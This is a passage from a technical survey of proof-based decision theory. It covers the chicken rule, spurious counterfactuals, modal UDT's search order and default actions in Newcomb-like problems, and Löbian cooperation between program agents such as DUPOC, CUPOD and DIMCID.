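An agent that reasons with probabilities might calculate its expected payoff *given* that it takes some action. This requires dividing by the probability that it takes the action, which is 0 if the agent is certain that it won't. Demski gave this as a reason to keep the chicken rule, in a version that makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability 0.

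Benson-Tilsen warns that this version may be too weak. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to assign coherent probabilities to logical statements, including statements about the probabilities themselves. In that framework, the rule may give the unwanted actions only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study agents that don't automatically know everything that follows from their beliefs, since they might not need to restrict their self-knowledge.

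An alternative is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that no action has probability 0. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested something similar, and Slepnev replied that it works only if all copies of the agent make the same random choice.

In Newcomb's problem, occasional random choices don't stop the agent from taking both boxes if the randomness in the prediction is independent of the randomness in the choice. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, but the call that predicts its choice and the call that makes it each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of picking an action at random. If the agent takes one box, its choice must have been random, so it gives no information about the prediction. The opaque box is full only if the prediction was also random and came out as one box, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000. Taking one box is then worth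 500 on average and taking both is worth 1,500, so the agent keeps taking both. Linking the two random choices would fix this, but Slepnev thought it unrealistic to expect such a link in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Contradictions that don't mention the choice

A forum post, *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, argues that the rule misses some spurious counterfactuals. In its example, an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. Brain scans might let someone prove that the agent pictures a 5 without first proving that it takes the 5. If it took the 10, it would have pictured a 10, so supposing that it takes the 10 leads to a contradiction. Any payoff can be derived from that contradiction, even though nobody has proved anything directly about the agent's choice.

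This doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If supposing that the agent takes the 10 leads to a contradiction, that reasoning is itself a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10. The rule applies if the agent's proof system can carry out that reasoning. An agent with a limited search could have a problem if it found the false payoff first and stopped before reaching the proof about its choice. The post also calls the rule a "hack" because it avoids one contradiction without defining what a counterfactual should be. Fallenstein's example supports that complaint better than the imagined brain scans do.

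### Using the rule without an oracle

Nesov's finite version of the rule only has to stop the agent from predicting its choice until it decides. Suppose the agent searches proofs in order of length, and the designer knows that the genuine payoffs have proofs no longer than L. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take some action, up to a length slightly greater than 2L. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it goes on to look at payoffs.

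The limit is 2L because PA may need two proofs to rule out an action. Suppose the agent found a spurious payoff for an action before the genuine one. Each payoff would have a proof of length at most L, and the two proofs combined would rule out the action in slightly more than 2L. The agent would already have found that combined proof and taken the action, which can't happen if PA is sound.

A reader noticed a possible circularity. The length of the first search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could make proofs about the agent longer, which would increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. In Newcomb's problem the genuine proofs don't depend on how the agent works, but in general the designer needs a value of L that is still large enough after the change. Slepnev's later agent without proof limits avoids having to know L in advance.

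In 2023 a LessWrong user independently rediscovered the rule and published it as a solution to spurious counterfactuals. The user called it Rosser's trick, after a device that the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The agent considers one action at a time and searches proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action. Otherwise it stops after the first length at which it finds a payoff for the action, records that payoff, and moves on to the next action. After considering every action, it takes the one with the highest payoff.

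This agent needs PA to be consistent, but not necessarily sound. If the agent found a proof that it won't take an action, it would take the action and halt. PA proves the outcome of any computation that halts, so it would also prove that the agent takes the action, which would make PA inconsistent.

The protection is narrower than in Nesov's version. If the first payoff has a proof of length n, the agent has checked only for proofs up to length n that it won't take the action. This blocks spurious payoffs whose proofs contain a proof that the agent won't take the action. It doesn't block a spurious payoff that is derived another way and has a slightly shorter proof than the genuine one. The user suggested searching further, perhaps to n + 100, but covering that case could require searching to roughly the combined length of the two proofs.

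Nesov replied that the chicken rule had dealt with spurious counterfactuals in 2011, that the later formulation in provability logic doesn't need the rule, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length also makes the oracle unnecessary. The user added a note about the earlier work but left the post up. Modal UDT doesn't need a separate rule because it has a finite list of outcomes and can start its search with the best one. The 2023 agent accepts any rational number as a payoff, so it has no best outcome to search for first and still needs the rule as a separate instruction.

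## Choosing what to do when no proof is found

Modal UDT hasn't reached its default action in any of the level tables so far. It does so only if every search fails. If the agent doesn't take an action in any row, PA proves every payoff for that action. If the action pays the same amount in every row where the agent takes it, PA proves that payoff. So the agent reaches its default only if each action appears in at least two rows with different payoffs. With two actions this takes four rows, so the default can't appear before row 4.

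Some problems do reach the default, and existing agents handle them in different ways.

### What existing agents do

The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives up ("break down and cry because the universe is unfair") unless PA proves a payoff for every action.

A reader thought this was too strict and suggested that if PA proves no positive payoff for an action, the agent should assume for this one decision that the action yields 0. The reader argued that no value is more likely than any other, so the possible payoffs average out to 0. Slepnev replied that the change would work, but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable payoff. Such worlds often come up in games between players with different payoffs, and Slepnev didn't want to imply having a good solution for those.

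Assuming 0 also causes problems in simpler worlds. Taken literally, the suggestion applies to any action without a provable *positive* payoff, so an agent that can prove one action loses 5 and another loses 100 would treat both as 0. A designer could fix this by assuming 0 only where PA proves no payoff at all, but the agent's choice would then depend on where the zero point of the utility scale is set. If one action provably yields 5 and the other has no provable payoff, the agent takes the first. If the designer then subtracts 10 from every payoff, which doesn't change how the outcomes rank, the first action provably yields −5 and the agent takes the other.

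Another reader considered a weaker condition, under which the agent acts if one action's utility is provably at least as high as every other action's.

When modal UDT finds no proof, it returns a fixed action, and its designers have mostly treated the choice of that action as unimportant. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, the two-action program defaults to its last action, while the general program defaults to its first. The general program follows a definition that specifies only "an arbitrary action".

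### A predictor that searches for proofs

Fallenstein and Soares used their evaluator to test modal UDT on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. They found that modal UDT takes its default action in this problem, so the default decides the outcome.

Call taking the opaque box alone one-boxing, and taking both boxes two-boxing. There are four possible outcomes, from best to worst:

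- 1,001,000, if the agent two-boxes and the opaque box is full
- 1,000,000, if it one-boxes and the box is full
- 1,000, if it two-boxes and the box is empty
- 0, if it one-boxes and the box is empty

Suppose the designer lists one-boxing first. The predictor's search follows the same rule as the agent's, so the box is full in a row if the agent one-boxes in every earlier row:

| Row | First provable statement | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
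|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing → 1,001,000 | one-boxes | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing → 1,000,000 | one-boxes | empty | 0 |
| 4 and later | none | default | empty | 1,000 or 0 |

In row 0 everything is provable, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full. That rules out "one-boxing yields 1,001,000", which is impossible anyway. In row 1 the agent therefore tries two-boxing, and it gets 1,001,000 because its only earlier choice was to one-box.

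That success keeps "two-boxing yields 1,001,000" provable in row 2. But the predictor can no longer prove that the agent one-boxes, so the box is empty and the agent gets 1,000. The best remaining statement is "one-boxing yields 1,000,000", which was true in row 0 and has not been tested since. The agent acts on it in row 3 and gets nothing.

By row 4, one-boxing has paid both 1,000,000 and 0, and two-boxing has paid both 1,001,000 and 1,000. PA proves no payoff for either action, so the agent takes its default from then on. It gets 1,000 if the default is two-boxing and 0 if it is one-boxing.

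The result changes if the designer lists two-boxing first:

| Row | First provable statement | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 2 | one-boxing → 1,001,000 | one-boxes | empty | 0 |
| 3 and later | one-boxing → 0 | one-boxes | empty | 0 |

Here the agent first one-boxes in row 2, when the box is already empty. One-boxing yields 0 in every row where the agent tries it, so "one-boxing yields 0" stays provable. Two-boxing has paid two different amounts by then, so it has no provable payoff. The agent one-boxes because it can prove that doing so yields 0. It never reaches its default, even if the default is two-boxing and would have earned 1,000.

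| Listed first | Default | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | two-boxing | two-boxes | 1,000 |
| one-boxing | one-boxing | one-boxes | 0 |
| two-boxing | either | one-boxes | 0 |

A designer who uses the first-listed action as the default gets 0 whichever action that is. Soares and Fallenstein's default, the alphabetically first action, has the same result if the search is also alphabetical, so renaming the actions wouldn't help.

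An agent that one-boxes without searching for anything gets 1,000,000. No version of modal UDT in the table does better than an agent that always two-boxes.

### Why a one-boxing default leaves the box empty

The agent can one-box by default, with certainty, and still find the box empty, because the predictor responds to whether PA *proves* that the agent one-boxes, not to whether it actually does.

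The proof for the program that always one-boxes is a single line of code. For modal UDT, PA would also have to prove that the agent's searches fail, since the agent returns its default only if they do. That would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

The table with one-boxing listed first leads to the same conclusion. The agent two-boxes in rows 1 and 2 before the default applies, so the designer's choice of default cannot influence the predictor.

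PA+3, which excludes the first three rows, does prove that the agent with a one-boxing default one-boxes. But giving the predictor PA+3 instead of PA changes the table. The box is then full in rows 0 to 3, and the agent two-boxes in rows 1 to 4, one-boxes in row 5 and reaches its default in row 6. PA+3 can't exclude rows 3 and 4, so the new predictor has no proof of one-boxing either, and the box stays empty.

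The result is different if the agent has a limit on proof length instead of an oracle. A limited search always ends, so PA can prove what the agent returns. If the search finds nothing and the agent one-boxes by default, a predictor with a much higher limit could prove that the agent one-boxes and fill the box.

### Giving up and guessing on the same problem

The 2011 agent gives up on this problem. Suppose its chicken rule checks one-boxing first. The rule makes the agent one-box in row 0, where it gets 1,000,000, and two-box in row 1, where it gets 1,001,000. In row 2 the agent compares these two payoffs and two-boxes, but the box is now empty, so it gets only 1,000. From row 3 on, PA proves no payoff for two-boxing.

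PA still proves that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 when the agent gives up, but only because the agent never acts on the theorem. An agent that assumes 0 for two-boxing would compare 1,000,000 with 0 in row 3, one-box, and find the box empty. One-boxing would then also have paid two different amounts. From row 4 on, this agent assumes 0 for both actions and needs a tie-breaking rule.

An agent that assumes 0 therefore still needs a default here. The tie-breaking rule becomes that default and determines which of the same two payoffs, 1,000 or 0, the agent gets.

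The weaker condition doesn't help with this order either. PA can't prove whether two-boxing pays 1,001,000 or 1,000, so it can't prove that either action is at least as good as the other, and the agent still gives up.

### Too few counterfactuals or ambiguous ones

In the forum post *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes two ways PA can fail to give a usable answer about an action. The post is about how to judge what *another* agent would have got by acting differently. Soares had shown that the obvious method can give wrong answers about an agent that always takes the same action, like the program that only returns "Low". Fallenstein wanted a definition that at least reports an error in such cases.

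An action *leads to* an outcome, in this definition, if PA proves that the action yields the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. That leaves three cases:

- The action leads to exactly one outcome.
- PA proves that the agent won't take the action. There are then too few counterfactuals, because every outcome is provable and none of the proofs is informative.
- PA doesn't rule out the action but proves no outcome for it. The counterfactuals are then ambiguous, because the action has one outcome in some situations consistent with PA's axioms and a different outcome in others.

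In a level table, the designer can tell these cases apart by looking at the rows where the agent takes the action. If those rows all have the same payoff, the action leads to that payoff. If the payoffs differ, the counterfactuals are ambiguous. If there are no such rows, there are too few counterfactuals.

Under this definition, the program that always returns "Low" has too few counterfactuals for Med and High. Fallenstein considers this the reasonable answer. In the logical formulas for such a program and its world, the agent's actions are just the constants "true" and "false". The world's formula may contain several of these constants, and nothing marks which of them came from running the agent, so the question "What if the agent had done something else?" has no clear meaning.

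If PA rules out an action, modal UDT's search succeeds in the first round, as in the five-and-ten problem with "take 10" listed first. Having too few counterfactuals can therefore never make modal UDT take its default action. It takes the default only if the counterfactuals are ambiguous for *every* action, as in the proof-based version of Newcomb's problem with one-boxing listed first.

### When a problem is informative enough

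Fallenstein calls an agent and its world *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of those outcomes. It can't stop its search earlier, because a proof of a better outcome would mean that some action leads to it.

This definition is slightly too narrow because it excludes the harmless case where PA rules out taking the 5. Fallenstein therefore calls the pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves that some action yields the best possible outcome. In the second case the agent gets the best outcome, even if PA proves nothing useful about the other actions.

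In a sufficiently informative problem, the default doesn't matter because some search always succeeds. The default can also be irrelevant in other problems. In Newcomb's problem with two-boxing listed first, two-boxing is ambiguous and no action provably yields 1,001,000. The agent still finds one usable theorem, that one-boxing yields 0, so it never reaches its default. A designer who checked only whether the agent had used its default would therefore find nothing wrong.

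The test applies to an agent and a world together, so changing the agent alone can change the result. In the problem where action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it isn't, listing action 2 first makes the pair sufficiently informative, because PA then proves that action 1 wins. If action 1 is listed first, it is ambiguous, and PA proves only that action 2 loses.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a good result. Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem is fully informative, yet modal UDT gets 5 in it when it could have gotten 10.

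### How to tell that the agent is using its default

The agent's action alone doesn't show whether the agent acted on a proof or used its default. With a one-boxing default, modal UDT one-boxes and gets 0 in either search order, but it uses the default only if one-boxing comes first in the search.

A designer can check whether an agent uses its default by running the calculation twice with different defaults. If it does, each run returns its own default; otherwise, both runs return the same action. Two runs are enough because the default has no effect until every search has failed, and a search that fails in one row fails in every later row. The choice of default therefore doesn't affect whether the agent reaches it.

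The full table also shows the designer which actions are ambiguous and where their payoffs changed. An action that looked good at first but later had a lower payoff, like one-boxing in row 3, is a warning that the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

A limited search can fail because PA has no proof or because the proof is longer than the limit, as in the five-and-ten problem with a long calculation before the 10. A designer can raise the limit and try again, but another failure doesn't show which cause is responsible. For programs with such limits, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* writes the default as an explicit "else" branch and uses Lean to check proofs of what the programs do.

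### Which default to choose

A designer can analyse a constant default, because the translation into provability logic needs a definite action for the case where every search fails. Separate copies of the agent will also all return the same action in that case. A random default would lose both advantages. In the proof-based Newcomb problem, choosing by a fair coin toss would average 500.

If the designer can calculate the whole table, choosing the default is easy. The agent reaches its default in any case, so the designer can work out the payoff for each candidate and keep the best. In Newcomb's problem with one-boxing listed first, the best default is two-boxing. But a designer who chooses the default this way has solved the problem by hand and hard-coded the answer.

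Without that calculation, a sensible default is the action with the best worst case. In Newcomb's problem this is two-boxing, which earns at least 1,000 because the clear box always holds that much, while one-boxing may earn nothing. An agent with this default still one-boxes in the ordinary version of the problem, because it proves that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and never reaches the default.

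The safe choice can still lose the agent money. If the agent's proof search has a short limit and the predictor's has a very long one, a two-boxing default may lead the predictor to prove that the agent two-boxes and leave the box empty. A one-boxing default could have earned 1,000,000. Someone who knows the default might also trigger it by designing a world that the agent can't analyse.

A safe default also does not protect an agent whose search succeeds for a bad reason. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the 5 even though its default is to take the 10.

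Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers a rule from work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, under which an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action achieves its goal. An ordinary default action breaks this rule because the agent takes it without such a proof. The designer could instead have the agent do nothing when it finds no proof, provided that doing nothing doesn't count as an action. That is safe only if nothing bad happens while the agent is idle, which the rule can't guarantee.

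Reporting an error is probably the best choice for a designer who is still testing an agent. A constant default hides that the agent had no reason for its choice, whereas the 2011 agent makes this obvious by giving up. But the world program needs an action back when it calls the agent, and may not return a payoff without one. If the world program assigns a payoff to "error", then "error" is another action, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should search for proofs about it too.

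Fallenstein's definition avoids this difficulty because it is used to evaluate the agent from outside and doesn't have to produce an action. A designer can also avoid it by giving the agent a constant default and having the evaluator report the status of each action separately. In the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein also suggests that an agent could search again in a stronger proof system when the result is ambiguous, which would postpone the use of the default.

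The evaluator should report ambiguous actions even when the agent never reaches its default. If two-boxing is listed first, the agent would never reach an error message in its last line, and would keep one-boxing for a payoff of 0. If the evaluator reported that two-boxing is ambiguous, the designer would learn that the agent had rejected it without knowing its payoff.

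## Setting orders and defaults for agents that reason about each other

In the problems so far, the default mattered only if the agent reached it, but when other programs read the agent's code and search for proofs about it, the default can matter even if the agent never uses it. Two programs that differ only in which action is the default and which one needs a proof can end up cooperating in one case and defecting in the other.

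### Cooperating or defecting by default

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs for this game. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is another name for FairBot. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is its mirror image:

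```
def DUPOC(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with DUPOC":
        return cooperate
    return defect

def CUPOD(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent defects against CUPOD":
        return defect
    return cooperate
```

DUPOC reaches mutual cooperation more easily than CUPOD. Many readers expect the opposite because CUPOD looks more generous. If PA is sound, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

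Löb's theorem makes DUPOC cooperate with its copy, as the FairBot example showed. The same argument makes CUPOD defect against its copy. Let D be the statement that CUPOD defects against its copy. PA proves □D → D from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves D. Both programs therefore take the action that needs a proof instead of their default.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result for DUPOC to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. They remark that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem philosophically consistent. The outcome is settled because the program needs a proof for one action and not for the other. They also give a version of the argument for two programs with different code. Let A and B be the statements that the first and the second program cooperate. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem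 then gives a proof of "A and B".

When DUPOC plays CUPOD, the level table looks like this:

| Row | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 and later | defects | cooperates |

Both searches succeed in row 0, so CUPOD defects there and DUPOC cooperates. Those actions make both searches fail in every later row, so CUPOD cooperates by default and DUPOC defects by default. CUPOD finds no proof of DUPOC's defection because DUPOC defects only if its search fails, and PA can't prove that this search fails without assuming PA's consistency.

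If two designers each have to submit one of these programs, the payoffs for the first designer are:

| First designer submits | Other submits DUPOC | Other submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3 | 4 |
| CUPOD | 0 | 1 |

DUPOC is the better choice whatever the other designer does, just as defection is in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But each designer gets 3 when both choose DUPOC, while each player gets only 1 when both defect in the ordinary game.

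### Other programs that defect by default

The two designers' programs don't have to be the same to cooperate. Critch and colleagues define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and otherwise defects. Oesterheld completes a set of proofs that DUPOC, CIMCIC and a version of PrudentBot cooperate with one another. All three defect by default. CliqueBot defects against all of them because none is an exact copy of it.

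Oesterheld also includes a program that runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Two such programs run each other until one of them stops and cooperates, and then every earlier run copies that cooperation. If the designer changed the stopping action to defection, both would defect. These programs therefore both take their stopping action, whereas two copies of DUPOC cooperate even though their default is to defect.

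### Searches with a length limit

Critch and colleagues prove that both results still hold if the programs search only proofs of up to k characters, as long as k is large enough. When they asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty about two copies of DUPOC, about 95% guessed that both would defect.

The proof uses the limited version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016) had established. Let p[k] be a statement about the programs with limit k, such as "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". The proof system must be able to show, for all k above some threshold, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. It then proves p[k] for all sufficiently large k. This requires two conditions on length:

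- f(k) must eventually exceed some fixed multiple of log k. Just writing down the number k takes about that many characters.
- Checking a proof inside the system must not take too long. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof of n characters needs a checking proof of at most a constant times n.

For copies of DUPOC or CUPOD, f(k) is k, so the first condition is easy to meet. For programs like CIMCIC, f(k) is half of k, which leaves room for the extra lines that turn a proof of mutual cooperation into a proof of the conditional.

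If k is too small, the outcomes reverse. No proof about another program fits into 10 characters, so two copies of CUPOD with that limit cooperate and two copies of DUPOC defect. A designer who tested CUPOD with a short limit might see it cooperate, and then see it defect after an upgrade raises the limit.

The order in which the programs read the proofs does not affect the result, because each program looks for only one statement. It does affect the running time. If the designer puts the right proof at the start of the list, both programs finish almost immediately.

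Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet, but they couldn't prove it for limited searches. One argument for the conjecture assumes that the proof system treats the two actions alike. The programs are mirror images, so they would then take opposite actions, and DUPOC would be the one to defect because it never cooperates with a defector. But the proof system might treat the actions differently, for example by needing longer proofs about one than about the other.

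*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* solves this by building an exactly symmetric proof system, with one symbol for each action and the same axioms applying to both. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. Lean has checked the proof of this result.

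### A program that always defects

Critch and colleagues also propose DIMCID, a program meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They pose its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* uses Löb's theorem to show that this answer is wrong.

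The opponent never defects, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true only if DIMCID defects. DIMCID therefore defects if and only if PA proves that it defects, and by Löb's theorem, it defects. The agent that took the 5 in the five-and-ten problem has the same formula, and the provable conditional is a spurious counterfactual.

The argument works against any opponent. If PA proves that DIMCID defects, it also proves that DIMCID's cooperation implies every statement, including that the opponent defects, so DIMCID defects. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore always defects and never uses its cooperative default. With a high enough limit, this also settles DUPOC against DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem. Since DIMCID defects, DUPOC can't prove that it cooperates, so both defect.

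CIMCIC looks similar but avoids this trap because it has, in effect, a chicken rule for cooperation. If PA proved that CIMCIC defects, PA would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and CIMCIC would cooperate.

The question of how CUPOD and CIMCIC play against each other was also on the list of open problems. If both programs have an oracle, a level table gives the outcome. In row 0, CIMCIC cooperates and CUPOD defects, and in every later row they do the reverse. CUPOD cooperates because it can never prove that CIMCIC defects, and CIMCIC defects because PA can't prove that CUPOD's search fails. This last step is less clear with limited searches, since PA can always prove that a finite search fails if the proof can be long enough.

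### Proving that another agent will use its default

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* explains why such a proof may not fit within the limit. Suppose that whenever a search of length k fails, a proof of at most k characters shows what the program then does by default. Consider a program that searches up to length k for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects by default. By the supposition, a proof of at most k characters shows that it defects. But the program would have found that proof, so the supposition is false.

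This makes some matches hard to settle. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC there is no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove within the same k characters that the other program's search fails. Whether a proof that short exists depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length ends in a contradiction, which is an open question in logic. With an oracle, DUPOC defects, because PA can't prove that the other program's search fails.

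Other agents can therefore rely much more easily on an action that follows from a successful search than on a default. A designer who wants others to be able to predict that an agent will cooperate should not make cooperation its default.

### A game with two good outcomes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer at least knows which outcome to aim for. Suppose instead that two agents each choose X or Y, and both do well if their choices match. Barasz and colleagues' paper leaves such games as an open problem. A natural agent tries to match the other:

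```
def agent(other):
    if PA proves "other plays X": return X
    if PA proves "other plays Y": return Y
    return the default action
```

Two agents with this code both play X by Löb's theorem, because if it is provable that both play X, each finds the proof in its first search and plays X. If both designers swap the two searches, both agents play Y by the same argument, and the defaults don't matter in either case.

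The defaults do matter if one agent looks for X first and the other looks for Y first:

| Row | Looks for X first | Looks for Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | Y |
| 1 | Y | X |
| 2 and later | default | default |

In row 0 each agent's first search succeeds. In row 1 the only provable fact about each agent is what it played in row 0, so each switches to the other's row 0 action, and their actions differ again. By row 2 both agents have played both actions, so no proof is left and both take their defaults.

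If the designers chose the same default, the agents still match. If each designer used their own first choice as the default, one agent plays X and the other plays Y. The designers therefore need to share either a search order or a default, and the agents can't work out either by proving things about each other.

An agent can also get the outcome it prefers without searching for proofs. If it always plays X, both versions of the matching agent will prove that it does and play X too. But if two designers both try this with different actions, their agents will fail to match.

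In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev says that agents with identical code and payoffs are easy to handle if they have an oracle, and that agents with different code are moderately difficult. The candidate solutions for limited searches work only because they "privilege one of the outcomes apriori, like Loebian cooperation".

A small change to the game shows why players with different payoffs, for whom Slepnev had no good solution, are so much harder. Suppose matching on X pays 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, matching on Y pays 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. If both agents are modal UDT, they search for their best payoff first, so they look for different outcomes even though their designers followed the same rule. If each designer lists the agent's favourite action first, the table is:

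| Row | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | Y | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | Y | X | 0 and 0 |
| 2 and later | X | Y | 0 and 0 |

From row 2 on, each agent plays its favourite because PA proves that doing so yields 0. Neither reaches its default, so a shared default can't help. If both designers list X first instead, every search has failed by row 4. The agents then take their defaults, so they match if their defaults are the same. A shared action order helps here only because it lets the agents reach a shared default.

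Alex Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) extends proof-based agents to games with any finite number of players and actions. One of its constructions starts with a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) and a target outcome that is better for everyone. Each agent plays its part in the target if it can prove that all the others play theirs, and otherwise defaults to its equilibrium strategy. Löb's theorem ensures that the agents reach the target, and the default ensures that nobody gains by deviating. This is a sensible use of a default, but the designers must all choose the same target.

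### Trying for one outcome after another

A designer might try to avoid relying on a single target by giving the agent several to check in order. Critch and colleagues propose this for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, encroaching, which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from mutual encroachment. Their agent, CDEBot, cooperates if it can prove that both cooperate. Failing that, it defects if it can prove that both defect. Otherwise, it encroaches.

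They want it to cooperate with DUPOC and to reach mutual defection with EUPOD, which encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects. They leave this as an open problem for limited searches, because the second search has to depend on the first one failing, and it isn't clear how to apply Löb's theorem there. If all the programs search in PA with an oracle, a level table shows that the simple version doesn't work in either order:

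| CDEBot looks first for | Against DUPOC | Against EUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| mutual cooperation | both cooperate | both encroach |
| mutual defection | CDEBot encroaches, DUPOC defects | both defect |

CDEBot looks for mutual cooperation first, so against EUPOD it cooperates in row 0, where every search succeeds, while EUPOD defects. PA therefore can't prove that both defect, or even that CDEBot defects, and from row 1 on both programs encroach. Searching first for mutual cooperation, which is impossible with EUPOD, prevents the mutual defection that the two programs could otherwise have reached.

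### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch uses a shorter argument for cooperation in groups, based on a lemma by James Payor. The lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. x implies "□x → x", because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So if x is provable, then "□x → x" is provable too.
3. By assumption, x is then true. PA has therefore proved □x → x.
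4. Since PA has proved this, it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By assumption again, PA proves x.

After step 3, one would normally apply Löb's theorem, but the stronger assumption makes that unnecessary. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x, available to everyone, would make x true. The lemma then shows that they all cooperate. Critch estimates that this takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first derives Löb's theorem.

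The lemma would work equally well with "everyone defects" as x, though, for agents that defect under the corresponding condition, so it doesn't determine the outcome by itself. One commenter asked whether the same argument would prove that not everyone cooperates, then realised that the agents' design already treats cooperating and defecting differently. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the related point that the strategy needs a definition of "cooperation" in advance, so it isn't yet a general way to make decisions. A commenter there describes acting on a proof of a *bad* outcome as "harmful fatalism", which fairly describes what two copies of CUPOD do.

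### A predictor with two valid predictions

Predictors raise the same problem. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the large box holds the 1,000,000. Suppose the agent takes only that box if it is full and takes both boxes if it is empty. Either prediction would then come true, because the predictor fills the box if it expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if it expects two-boxing.

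In a forum discussion of proof-based predictors, one participant asked which proof the predictor would find first. Another answered that a sound proof system can't prove both predictions, since only one is true. The first participant agreed, but pointed out that how the predictor searches determines which one is true.

Suppose the predictor looks for a proof of one-boxing first and fills the box if it finds one. If one-boxing is provable, the predictor fills the box and the agent one-boxes, so by Löb's theorem one-boxing is provable, and the agent gets 1,000,000. If the predictor instead looks for a proof of two-boxing first and leaves the box empty if it finds one, the same argument shows that the agent two-boxes and gets 1,000. The agent's code is the same in both cases, so its designer can't tell from the code alone how much it will earn.

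If the predictor reads proofs in a single sequence and acts on the first one of either kind, the answer is harder to find. Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove which kind comes first, as in the marked steps of the nine-line derivation. The first participant similarly guessed that the proof would have to refer to the details of the search.

That participant also suggested a predictor that looks only for proofs of one-boxing and leaves the box empty by default, much as FairBot defects by default. The other participant replied that this wouldn't help a UDT agent unless the agent's own search was one-sided too. That reply fits the earlier calculation for closed boxes, where modal UDT never got more than 1,000 from such a predictor.

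An agent with a one-sided search does much better. It one-boxes if PA proves that the box is full, and otherwise two-boxes. This agent and the predictor then stand in the same relation as two copies of DUPOC, so the predictor fills the box and the agent one-boxes for 1,000,000. But the agent also one-boxes when the box is full regardless of what it does, and so gives up the extra 1,000 it would get by two-boxing. Barasz and colleagues similarly criticize FairBot for cooperating even with a program that would have cooperated anyway.

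## Using a stronger proof system

So far, search order and default actions have mattered mostly because PA can't prove certain statements. An agent with more axioms can prove more, and Fallenstein proved that for a large class of problems, a strong enough proof system makes both choices irrelevant. This approach often fails when the world itself searches for proofs about the agent.

### Searching with an extra axiom

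Suppose the agent searches in PA plus one extra axiom, φ. PA+φ proves a statement exactly when PA proves "if φ, then that statement", so provability logic can already describe this agent. The only change to the level table is that a search in PA+φ succeeds in a row if the statement is true in every earlier row *where φ is true*.

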